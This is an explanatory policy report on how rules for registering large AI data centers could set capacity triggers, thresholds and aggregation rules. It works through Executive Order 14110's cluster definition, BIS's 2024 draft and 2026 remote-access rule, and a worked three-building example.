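# Capacity Thresholds and Aggregation Rules for Registering AI Data Centers

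## What must a registration rule for AI data centers define?

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses computers companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. US lawmakers and regulators have drafted several rules that would require operators of the largest ones to report to an authority. Registration is a modest duty, since the operator reports only the facility's existence, location and size. Deciding which facilities must be registered is harder.

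AI data centers run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The best-known are Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) describes how operators assemble them in layers. Four to eight accelerators typically share a server, and a rack (a tall cabinet) holds many servers. A pod joins several racks through a network so dense that any chip in it can exchange data with any other at nearly the same speed. A lower-capacity network connects the pods across the site. A current rack draws about 120 kilowatts, nearly as much as a hundred American homes, based on the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), which equates 100 megawatts (MW) with 80,000 households. The power ends up as heat, so the building needs large cooling equipment. It also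 needs backup batteries or generators and a high-capacity grid connection.

People want AI data centers registered for different reasons. Grid engineers worry about sudden swings in demand. On July 22, 2026, demand on the PJM grid in the eastern United States fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW after a routine fault on one power line, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026). Large customers' equipment had disconnected in response to the voltage dip, sooner than PJM thinks it should have.

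Researchers who study the risks of AI have another reason to want data centers registered. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that the most advanced AI development happens inside private companies, and that governments often depend on what those companies choose to report. That development needs data centers with tens of thousands of accelerators, which are much harder to hide than software. Environmental regulators lack basic figures on data centers' energy and water use. The Congressional Research Service notes that when the US Energy Information Administration piloted a survey of 50 data centers, nine answered.

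### Units of computing and power

FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse. FLOP counts the total arithmetic operations done, for instance over a whole training run, so it describes a model. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware can do those operations, so it describes a data center. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, sets a threshold for models at 10^26 total operations, including later fine-tuning. SecurityWeek mixed up the two measures in 2024 when it reported that the European Union's AI Act measures operations per second. The Act's figure of 10^25 is a total.

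A simple relation connects them:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × share of peak delivered)

Peak computing speed is the highest rate a chip or cluster could reach by its specification. Actual speed is lower, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Large training runs reach 40 to 70 percent of the peak, according to Van Berkel. Anyone can calculate the peak from a chip count and a data sheet, but actual speed depends on the software and the job, and changes from week to week.

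Peak speed also depends on precision, the number of bits (16, 8 or 4) that the chip uses for each number. On many accelerators, halving the bits doubles the peak, so a speed quoted without its precision is ambiguous by a factor of two or more. Manufacturers sometimes also quote a higher "sparse" figure, which assumes that the chip can skip certain zeros; the "dense" figure doesn't. Van Berkel puts a rack at about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s "8b-16b" and a one-gigawatt site of 8,000 racks at about 10^22, but 8,000 such racks add up to only 4 × 10^21. That 2.5-fold gap is tolerable in an engineering estimate but too large for a legal threshold.

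To compare sites with different chips, analysts often convert each site's chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed at a stated precision. Globaïa's *Datacenter buildout*, which draws on records kept by the research group Epoch AI, lists a site in Atlanta with 11,000 H100s and 1,448 older A100s. The site counts as 11,470 H100-equivalents, so each A100 counts as about a third of an H100.

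A threshold in megawatts must specify whether it applies to IT load or total site load. IT load is the power drawn by servers, storage and network equipment, while total site load also includes cooling and other overhead. The ratio of total site load to IT load is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. The Congressional Research Service gives 2 as typical of a small data center, which means half the power goes to cooling and other overhead; large new sites get much closer to 1. *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* (Howland, 2026) reports that the grid operator MISO would use both measures, classing any customer above 50 MW as a large load, and a large load as "computational" if at least 25 MW of it comes from IT equipment.

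### The four choices

Anyone drafting a registration rule has to settle four things:

- the trigger, meaning the quantity to be measured
- the threshold, meaning the value of that quantity at which the duty begins
- the aggregation rule, which determines what buildings, machines or companies to add together before comparing the sum with the threshold
- the moment of registration

A pending House bill, H.R. 9183, defines most of what a registration rule needs in one sentence. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), it would require yearly environmental reports from any facility "or connected group" that houses AI infrastructure and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW. The trigger is electrical power, and "connected group" is the aggregation rule. Its reach depends heavily on what "connected" means,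 since two buildings can share a power line, a data cable or an owner.

Proposals differ on whether to group data centers by location or by company. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid, proposes to define a "Computational Load Site" as one or more buildings "at a single location" (quoted in Brinckman, 2026, *NERC Computational Load Standards*). Heim and colleagues deliberately put the legal entity ahead of the physical site. The difference matters because a building's owner, its operator and the owner of the chips inside may be three separate firms. NERC (2026) proposes to register owners and operators as distinct types.

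A rule must also define when a project has to register. A draft bill in the U.S. House, the *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026*, lists several events that mark a project as real: a binding land contract or lease, a power agreement with a utility, the start of substantial site works, and the filing of final site plans or receipt of critical environmental permits. All of these can happen long before any chips are switched on. A rule could instead wait until the machines are installed or first run.

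A low threshold for single buildings may cover the same facilities as a high threshold for groups of buildings, so nobody can judge a threshold without knowing which capacity counts toward it.

### An example with three buildings

This section and later ones use a hypothetical case in which three buildings, A, B and C, each hold 20,000 identical accelerators. Each accelerator has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 dense 16-bit operations per second.

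| | Building A | Building B | Building C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Next to B | Next to A | 3 km away, with a fiber link |
| Owner of the building | Landlord | Same landlord | Cloud company X |
| Owner of the chips | Cloud company X | Company Y | Cloud company X |
| Peak speed (FLOP/s) | 5 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^19 |
| IT load | 36 MW | 36 MW | 36 MW |
| Site load | 45 MW | 45 MW | 45 MW |

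The PUE is 45 ÷ 36, or 1.25. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 dense 16-bit operations per second, so each building has the capacity of about 50,000 H100-equivalents.

Drafters have used thresholds of 10^20 FLOP/s, in a US executive order of 2023, and 50 MW of site load. No single building reaches either threshold, but together the three have 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s and 135 MW, which exceeds both. If the rule combines buildings on adjoining land, A and B count as one 90 MW site, and C is excluded. If it combines the chips that one company owns, X must count A and C together, while Y, which owns only the chips in B, has nothing to register. If it combines buildings connected by a fast data link, it might include all three, depending on how fast the fiber to C is.

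A rule must also define whether capacity exactly at the threshold triggers registration. Any two of the buildings total exactly 10^20 FLOP/s, so they must register if the threshold is "at least" 10^20 but not if it is "more than" 10^20. NERC's draft uses "greater than or equal to", and H.R. 9183 uses "in excess of". The rule must specify the numerical precision at which capacity is measured, too. If these chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, building A alone reaches 10^20 FLOP/s at that precision.

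The example also shows that a single building below the registration threshold could train a model that reaches the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations. At 40 percent of peak, building A delivers 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s and would complete the training in 5 million seconds, or 58 days. At 70 percent, it would need 33 days.

### What makes a trigger good

*The Role of Compute Thresholds* lists the properties that make training compute attractive to regulators. Compute is essential to training, objective and quantifiable. Developers can estimate it before training, and others can verify it afterwards. A high enough threshold also exempts small companies and academics. The article is about models, but most of its list also applies to data centers.

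Above all, the trigger should track the concern behind the rule. If that concern is dangerous AI, even compute is an indirect measure. More computing tends to yield more capable models, which may do more harm, but the article warns that compute is an imprecise indicator and recommends it only as a filter for closer scrutiny. A building's peak speed is less direct, since it shows only what someone could train there. Megawatts are a still weaker sign of AI capability because chips keep doing more computing per watt. The Congressional Research Service cites an International Energy Agency estimate that GPU performance per watt rose at least a hundredfold between 2008 and 2023.

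A threshold in megawatts can be applied earlier than one in computing speed, and outsiders can check it more easily. A developer has to negotiate a grid connection early, perhaps before choosing the chips, and the utility then has its own record of the load. Inspectors cannot count accelerators from outside the building, so to determine computing speed they need purchase records, entry to the building, or an estimate like those Epoch AI makes.

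A trigger should also be hard to game. An operator could lower delivered speed by running the machines badly during the test period. Peak speed can't be lowered this way, but it leaves room for dispute over precision. If the trigger is power, an operator could understate the planned load, though one who understates it too far will not have the electricity to run the site. None of these measures stops a developer from dividing a project into smaller parts, so the aggregation rule must address that.

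Finally, the trigger should exclude facilities that are irrelevant to the rule's purpose. NERC's proposed definition covers cryptocurrency mines and ordinary data centers along with AI. That is sensible for a grid rule, because a 60 MW mine that drops off the grid in an instant does the same damage as a 60 MW AI cluster. The FERC order *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), in which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission told NERC to write the rules, cites disturbances that involved such loads, including cryptocurrency mines. But the mine would be irrelevant in a registry meant to find places where someone could train a dangerous model. Drafters of such a registry have good reason to count accelerators or FLOP/s, which are harder to check and which a grid regulator has good reason to ignore. Drafters who borrow the other kind of rule's trigger for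 convenience should expect to catch the wrong facilities at the margin.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

No country appears to have a registry in force that covers data centers based on their computing capacity. The United States came closest. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, according to the department's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

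Rules that use electrical power as a trigger are further along. Texas already applies a 75 MW threshold to all large loads, including factories. NERC has proposed covering computational loads of 50 MW or more that are connected at 100 kilovolts or above. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the proposal still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators in mid-October. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC sent it to FERC in November. Brinckman's August timetable put approval in the first quarter of 2027.

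Other measures concern resources or models. California's governor signed seven data center laws on September 21. The summary in Xinhua's *California enacts 7 laws tightening data center rules* (2026) says they deal with electricity, water, workforce and land use, and does not mention computing capacity. H.R. 9183 remains a bill in Congress. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes another bill that would create a public registry of frontier models (the most advanced ones), which providers would have to join before putting a model on the market. That registry would cover models but not the data centers that train them.

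## How did Executive Order 14110 define a reportable computing cluster?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up two reporting requirements. Companies developing the most powerful AI models had to report on their training plans, security and safety tests. Companies also had to report any "potential large-scale computing cluster", even if they never trained a model of their own.

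### The four conditions

The text of the order in the Federal Register (2023) describes a cluster as containing a set of machines that meet four conditions:

- they are "physically co-located in a single datacenter"
- they are "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s"
- their theoretical maximum capacity is 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second
- that capacity is "for training AI"

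The order defines 33 terms, but not "datacenter", "machine" or "computing cluster". It left unclear whether two halls on one campus, like buildings A and B in the example, were one datacenter or two. The second condition sets a minimum data rate for the links between machines. "Transitively" means that a chain of such links is enough, so two machines could belong to the same cluster without a direct connection.

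The third condition concerns peak computing speed, so an idle cluster counted the same as a busy one. The order covered models trained with "greater than" 10^26 operations, but clusters with a capacity "of" 10^20 operations per second, which presumably meant at least that much. The words "for training AI" could mean either that only speeds usable in training counted or that clusters built purely to run finished models were exempt.

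The duty applied to companies, individuals and other organizations that "acquire, develop, or possess" a cluster. This wording is broad enough to include a university, but it doesn't obviously include the landlord who owns buildings A and B but none of the chips inside. It is also unclear whether a customer who rents a whole cluster from a cloud company "possesses" it.

The 10^20 definition applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set the technical conditions. Under the order, the Secretary had to do this after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and had to keep updating the conditions.

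The order also applied this definition to foreign customers of American cloud companies. It directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring those companies to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a model that could help with cyberattacks. Until Commerce wrote its own test, a model counted as one of these only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster that met the definition. A foreign customer could therefore have avoided a report by spreading the training over several smaller clusters, but this would not have exempted an American developer, because the size of the training run alone was enough to trigger the domestic duty to report.

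The order based its domestic duties on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defense. The order did not name a section, but Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, inferred from the wording that it meant section 705, and Commerce later confirmed this. Section 705 allows the president to demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, normally uses this power to survey industries that matter for defense. Before 2024, it had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994.

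### How many chips are 10^20 operations per second?

Nvidia's H100 was the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order. The threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s or about a quarter of that, depending on how operations are counted.

| How the operations are counted | Peak speed of one H100 (FLOP/s) | H100s needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | 101,000 |
| Dense, 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 50,500 |
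| Sparse, 8-bit | 3.96 × 10^15 | 25,300 |

AI computing consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. The dense rating assumes the chip performs every multiplication. The sparse rating is twice as high because it assumes the developer has set two of every four neighboring numbers in one grid to zero, which lets the chip skip them and finish in half the time.

A datacenter with 60,000 H100s would have been reportable at 8 bits but not at 16. One with 30,000 would have been reportable only if sparse speeds counted. Data Center Dynamics raised the question of precision the week the order was signed, and called 16-bit the most likely reading because AI companies usually report performance that way. The phrase "for training AI" arguably excludes the sparse figure, since ordinary training doesn't produce zeros in the regular pattern the chip needs to reach sparse speeds.

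The order defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", according to the copy of *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) kept by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The definition doesn't specify a bit length. It also includes assignments (storing a number), which chip makers leave out of their ratings.

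### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS first sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the most powerful models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, major developers and computing providers had sent in their first answers by September. BIS then published a draft regulation in the Federal Register (2024) that would have made reporting an ongoing requirement and changed the definition of a cluster.

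| | Order, October 2023 | Draft regulation, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A single datacenter | No condition |
| Network | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Peak speed | "of" 10^20 | Greater than 10^20 |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | "without sparsity" |
| Multiplying and adding | Not mentioned | Two operations |
| Precision | Not stated | Not stated |

Excluding sparsity removed the lowest of the three H100 counts. BIS would also have counted multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third as two operations, following industry convention. Accelerators spend most of their time on this step, so counting it as one operation would have doubled the dense 16-bit threshold to about 202,000 H100s. But BIS still didn't choose a precision, so the threshold could be either 101,000 or 50,500 H100s.

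Removing the single-datacenter condition was a bigger change, and BIS did not explain it. If a company had 60,000 H100s in each of two datacenters, neither would have met the order's definition at 16-bit precision, but under the draft the company might have had to report them as one cluster, depending on how they were linked. The draft regulation requires "data center networking", while the preamble's summary of the change uses only "networking". An operator could have argued that a fiber line between two towns is not data center networking.

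Cloud company X, with a combined capacity of exactly 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits in buildings A and C, would have had nothing to report under either text. With one more accelerator, it would have had to report under the draft if the fiber link counted.

The draft also made the reporting duty depend more on who held a cluster and less on where it was. It applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to individuals located in the United States, and to organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. A US company would have had to report a large cluster abroad. A foreign company that owned a cluster in Virginia might not have had to report it unless it held the machines through a US subsidiary.

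Companies had to notify BIS every quarter, on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15. Each notice had to include activities planned for the following six months, so BIS could have learned of some clusters before they existed. BIS would send questions after each notice, and the company had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report then had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

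The order required reports from anyone who possessed a cluster, but the draft regulation required them for events: "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. This change caused confusion about whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked in its comment on *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The preamble gives a partial answer. Under it, a company had to keep filing for as long as it met the requirements, but could send a simple notice if nothing had changed. The draft regulation itself doesn't include that provision explicitly.

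### What commenters objected to

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Trade groups disputed the estimate of hours. CCIA (2024), which represents computer and internet companies, divided 5,000 by 15 to get 333 hours per company and called that a vast underestimate. SIIA, a software industry association, made the same calculation and reached the same conclusion in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024). Both asked for reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber asked for annual ones. None of the three offered its own estimate of the hours. The Chamber also described 333 hours as the most BIS expected any company to spend, but it is the lowest average consistent with BIS's estimates. If only five companies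 had to report, they would average 1,000 hours each.

By contrast, *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the youth AI advocacy group Encode Justice, called the rule narrow and non-burdensome. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wanted more reporting. It proposed requiring a company to notify BIS promptly, for example within a business week, if it unexpectedly decided to train a model above the threshold. The burden argument is much weaker against a bare registry of clusters. The Chamber's list of the staff needed for reporting includes the people who evaluate models and test them for dangerous behavior, and a company doesn't need them to report an address and a chip count.

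CCIA and SIIA also asked BIS for a consistent way to measure compute. Both recommended principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Those principles cover the total computing used to train a model, so they would not have settled which precision to use when rating a cluster. Neither group mentioned this problem in its comment.

The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* objected more fundamentally that computing power is a poor measure of risk. The think tank argued that some models trained with a lot of computing pose little threat, while a smaller but better-performing model could be far more dangerous, so it wanted thresholds based on performance instead. MIRI accepted part of this. It estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and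 added that fine-tuning or more computing at the time of use can make a model more capable than its original training would suggest. It still considered training compute the best measure available. Encode Justice largely agreed, and suggested revising the thresholds twice a year.

The disagreement is real for models, but the think tank's alternative doesn't work for clusters, because tests of model performance can't be applied to a building. An authority can test a model only once it exists, whereas a cluster registry shows where someone could train the next one. The objection is still a reason to set the threshold for clusters low and revise it often.

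The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks, thought the threshold might be too high. A cluster at 10^20 operations per second would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or between 11 and 12 days. A footnote in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) therefore suggested that 10^19 might be more appropriate, since that is roughly the speed needed to finish such a run in a quarter of a year. That calculation assumes the chips run at full peak speed. At a more realistic 40 percent of peak, finishing in 90 days takes a cluster rated at about 3 × 10^19, or about 32,000 H100s at dense 16-bit. That is still below the threshold, so a company could have trained a reportable model in an unreported cluster such as building A. BIS would have learned about the training run only through the separate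 duty on models, which relied on the developer to report it.

The single-datacenter limit attracted almost no attention. Future of Life Institute recommended a registry of large groups of advanced chips and copied the order's definition, including the limit that BIS had just dropped. CCIA described the draft's thresholds as based on those of the order. This was an easy mistake to make, because BIS wrote in the notice that it had included the order's technical conditions and was also seeking comments on updated ones, but the draft regulation contains only the updated ones. MIRI came closest to the underlying problem when it asked BIS to collect information on cloud customers who stayed below the threshold, since they might be trying to avoid it.

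Some opponents argued that the government had no power to impose the reporting duty. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian-leaning advocacy group, called the order a misuse of emergency powers and asked BIS to withdraw the rule. Bullock and colleagues had already considered two such arguments, that the Defense Production Act concerns production rather than restriction and that AI is not a national emergency, and found both legally dubious. Section 705 of the Act gives the president wide power to collect information, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. BIS argued that military equipment, signals intelligence and cybersecurity would increasingly depend on the most capable models, so the government needed to know who had the hardware to make them. It is less clear whether a law that BIS had mostly used for surveys can support permanent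 quarterly reporting, and no court ruled on this before the order was revoked. A later analysis in Lawfare says the order set a precedent that makes it harder to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI, but that not every demand under the Act would be lawful.

### Revocation and later definitions

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) welcomed this as a "critical first step". BIS had not finished its rule by then and appears never to have issued a final version. AGORA's entry for the draft, based on a copy from November 2024, lists it as not finalized.

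The revocation left section 705 in place, so a later president could have revived the duty without a new law. That may no longer be possible, because most powers under the Defense Production Act were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee had voted 41–0 in April for a bill to extend them by five years. Anyone planning a new registry under the Act would first need to check whether Congress renewed those powers.

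The order's definition had some influence on other drafters. Like the Future of Life Institute's proposal, California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, used the order's figures of 100 Gbit/s and 10^20. The bill left out the single-datacenter condition and specified a capacity of "at least" 10^20, which removed the doubt about clusters exactly at the threshold.

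The Trump administration used a different measure, electrical load, in its July 2025 order to speed up permits. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data generation. The definition contains no figure for computing speed, and it explicitly includes facilities that only run finished models.

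## Can peak computing speed or a chip count be the trigger?

Peak computing speed can work as a trigger if the rule fixes every step of the calculation. Executive Order 14110 didn't specify the numerical precision, and that choice can change the result more than any other step. A chip count only works if the authority has already rated each type of chip and published the ratings.

### Calculating a cluster's peak speed

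For a cluster with one type of chip, the formula is:

peak speed = number of accelerators × specified peak speed of one accelerator

The rule has to specify the precision at which speed is measured and whether the figure is dense or sparse. If a cluster contains several types of chip, the operator calculates the combined speed of each type and adds the results. At the Atlanta site mentioned earlier, 11,000 H100s contribute about 1.09 × 10^19 FLOP/s at dense 16-bit precision, and 1,448 A100s add only 0.05 × 10^19.

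Building A in the example has 20,000 accelerators. If each halving of precision doubles their speed, the building has three different peak speeds:

| Precision (dense) | One accelerator (FLOP/s) | Building A (FLOP/s) | Must it register at 10^20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.5 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^19 | No |
| 8-bit | 5 × 10^15 | 10^20 | Only if the threshold is "at least" 10^20 |
| 4-bit | 10^16 | 2 × 10^20 | Yes |

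The hardware is the same in all three rows. If the rule doesn't state a precision, an operator who would rather not register can reasonably quote the 16-bit speed, and the authority can reasonably quote the 4-bit speed. Including sparse speeds would double every figure again. Limiting the rule to speeds usable "for training" doesn't remove the ambiguity, because developers have moved much of their training from 16 to 8 bits and some have experimented with 4.

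The rule should also use the manufacturer's specified speed, not the speed the operator has set. Operators sometimes cap their chips' speed to save power. If the capped speed counted, they could drop below the threshold by changing a software setting, then change it back. The specification has to be for the exact model, because versions of the same chip can differ. Nvidia sold the H100 both as a server module and as a plug-in card, and the card has only about three-quarters of the module's peak speed.

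### Why chips deliver less than their peak

Much of the loss comes from memory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which proposes a way to pause AI development worldwide, explains this using arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations per memory operation. If each accelerator in building A can read 4 trillion 16-bit numbers per second from its memory, it must perform 625 operations per number to reach its peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second.

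Training can bring a chip close to its peak speed because the chip processes many pieces of text together and uses each number it loads many times. Writing a reply to a single user takes only about two operations per number, so the chip would run at about 0.3 percent of its peak. Companies that run models for the public raise this share by handling many users' requests together.

Chips also lose time waiting for data from other chips and recovering from breakdowns. Large training runs typically achieve 40 percent of peak speed, so a cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s would deliver 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

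Al Ramiah and colleagues considered memory speed and network bandwidth as triggers but judged both too complex and variable. They would use these measures for secondary checks and keep FLOP or FLOP/s as the main trigger. The same reasoning favors peak over delivered speed for a registry. A site that answers chatbot requests at a few percent of its peak could switch to training next month with the same chips. If delivered speed were the trigger, the site might enter and leave the registry each time its work changed.

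### Total processing performance

BIS ran into the precision problem when it had to decide which chips need an export license. Its solution was total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The rules for sparsity and for counting operations are the same as in BIS's 2024 draft regulation. If a chip can work at several precisions, its TPP is the highest value across those precisions.

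Each of building A's accelerators has a TPP of 40,000, whether calculated at 16 bits (2,500 × 16), 8 bits (5,000 × 8) or 4 bits (10,000 × 4). The whole building has a TPP of 800 million. A threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits would translate to a TPP of 1.6 billion, so building A has half the capacity needed to trigger registration, whichever precision the operator chooses. An H100 also has the same TPP at 16 and 8 bits, about 15,800.

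This works well only if speed doubles each time the bit length halves, and not every chip behaves that way. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has the same 16-bit and 8-bit speeds as the accelerators in the example, but its 4-bit speed is about 15,000 trillion operations per second, three times its 8-bit speed. Its TPP is therefore 60,000. If building A held 20,000 of these chips, its total would be 1.2 billion instead of 800 million, even though it would be no faster for a developer who trains at 8 or 16 bits.

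TPP therefore settles which precision applies, but it can overrate a chip for work at other precisions. That seems acceptable for a registry. The Blackwell Ultra's raw speed varies sixfold between 16 and 4 bits, while the product of speed and bit length varies only by a factor of 1.5. The error also leads to too many registrations rather than too few, and registering is a modest duty.

### How the November 2026 rule measures "significant" computing power

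The United States now applies TPP to the computing power that data centers supply, not just to single chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in effect since November 19, is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in other countries. It requires a license to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a country, if the supplier knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers data centers that provide such computing power to companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of these places.

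The threshold is more than 12 million "aggregate TPP", according to summaries by the law firms Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026) and Wiley (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). This equals about 760 H100s, or 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits, less than a hundredth of the threshold in Executive Order 14110.

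Only computing power provided to the covered customers counts toward the limit. If cloud company X rents 300 of building A's 20,000 accelerators to a Chinese company, it provides exactly 12 million TPP and stays within the limit. Renting that company a 301st accelerator would exceed it.

It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them together. The Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. If each customer has a separate limit, X could rent 300 accelerators to each of ten Chinese companies without a license. If all customers share one limit, X would exceed it by renting 200 to each of two companies.

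A speed threshold also doesn't measure how long the customer uses the chips. A company that rents 3,000 accelerators for a day presumably exceeds the limit, while one that rents 300 for a year doesn't, although the second gets 36 times as much computing.

The 12 million can be at one data center or spread across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. X's buildings A and C might qualify, depending on how X uses the fiber link. The firm considers the threshold and the aggregation method key issues and suggests that companies think about commenting on them. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027.

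BIS justifies the restriction by citing computing power that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models. Running them is the more plausible concern at this scale, because 760 H100s at 40 percent of peak would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations but could run a finished model for many users. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to the right level for a registry of places that could train frontier models, though such a registry could more easily adopt the unit in which the threshold is measured.

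BIS had added up TPP before, under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to a BIS FAQ, the TPP that the agency approved for export counted against the host country's allocation, or against the company's own allocation if it had one. BIS never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally rescinded it.

### Counting chips

A rule could also set its threshold at a number of accelerators, such as 20,000. Chips are easy to count, and they come with invoices, delivery notes and serial numbers. The authority could compare an operator's filing with the manufacturers' sales records.

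These records are better at showing who owns chips than where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to enforce international AI agreements, cites Epoch AI's estimates for the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but the facilities it identified housed only 15 percent of the worldwide total. The comparison is a little unfair because Epoch AI searched only for large facilities. Still, a rule that counts all the chips a company owns could rely largely on sales records, while a rule that counts the chips at each site would also need delivery addresses and records of later moves.

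A plain chip count ignores differences in speed between accelerators. A Blackwell Ultra, for example, is about eight times as fast as an A100 at 16 bits. A site with 20,000 A100s has a peak of 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, compared with 5 × 10^19 for building A. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for this but requires everyone to use the same conversion table.

The H100-equivalent counts in the table also depend on numerical precision. Building A has about 50,000 H100-equivalents at 16 or 8 bits but about 100,000 at 4 bits, because the H100 has no faster mode for 4-bit numbers and Building A's chips do. The authority can prevent disputes by publishing a single H100-equivalent value for each model of chip. The simplest way would be to divide the chip's TPP by 15,800. Exporters need the TPP to find out whether a chip requires a license, so somebody has already calculated it for most chips on the market.

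The rule must also define which chips count. Koopmanschap and Barten make this point about international agreements, and limit their analysis to AI accelerators, leaving out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. A list of product names goes out of date with every new release. It is especially likely to miss chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own data centers, because these companies can start using a new model before the authority knows about it.

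A minimum performance per chip would cover new models automatically. US export law sets one. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the main category of controlled chips starts at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips that also have enough performance per unit of area. A registry that copied these figures could miss large sites. A site with 100,000 chips of 1,500 TPP each would have the capacity of about 9,500 H100s, but none of it would count. Export officials need a high minimum because they deal with chips one shipment at a time. A registry doesn't, because its threshold for the whole site already exempts small users. It could set a low minimum to cover new chips and use the published table to rate them.

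### Memory capacity and chips in storage

Memory capacity could be a second trigger. It doesn't depend on numerical precision, and it would catch some sites that a speed threshold misses. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market under US export controls, has about 15 percent of the H100's peak speed but more memory, 96 gigabytes compared with 80. By peak speed, a site with 20,000 H20s would count as only 3,000 H100-equivalents. But running trained models often depends more on memory than on speed, and for that work the site could match many more than 3,000 H100s.

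A memory trigger adds little for training, because a site fast enough to train a frontier model in a reasonable time will almost always have enough memory for it. Common training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so a model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes, plus working space. If each of building A's 20,000 accelerators has 200 gigabytes, 80 of them could hold those 16 terabytes.

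A memory trigger therefore makes sense mainly if the registry is also meant to find sites that run models at large scale. It should count only memory attached to accelerators, since ordinary data centers have plenty of other memory.

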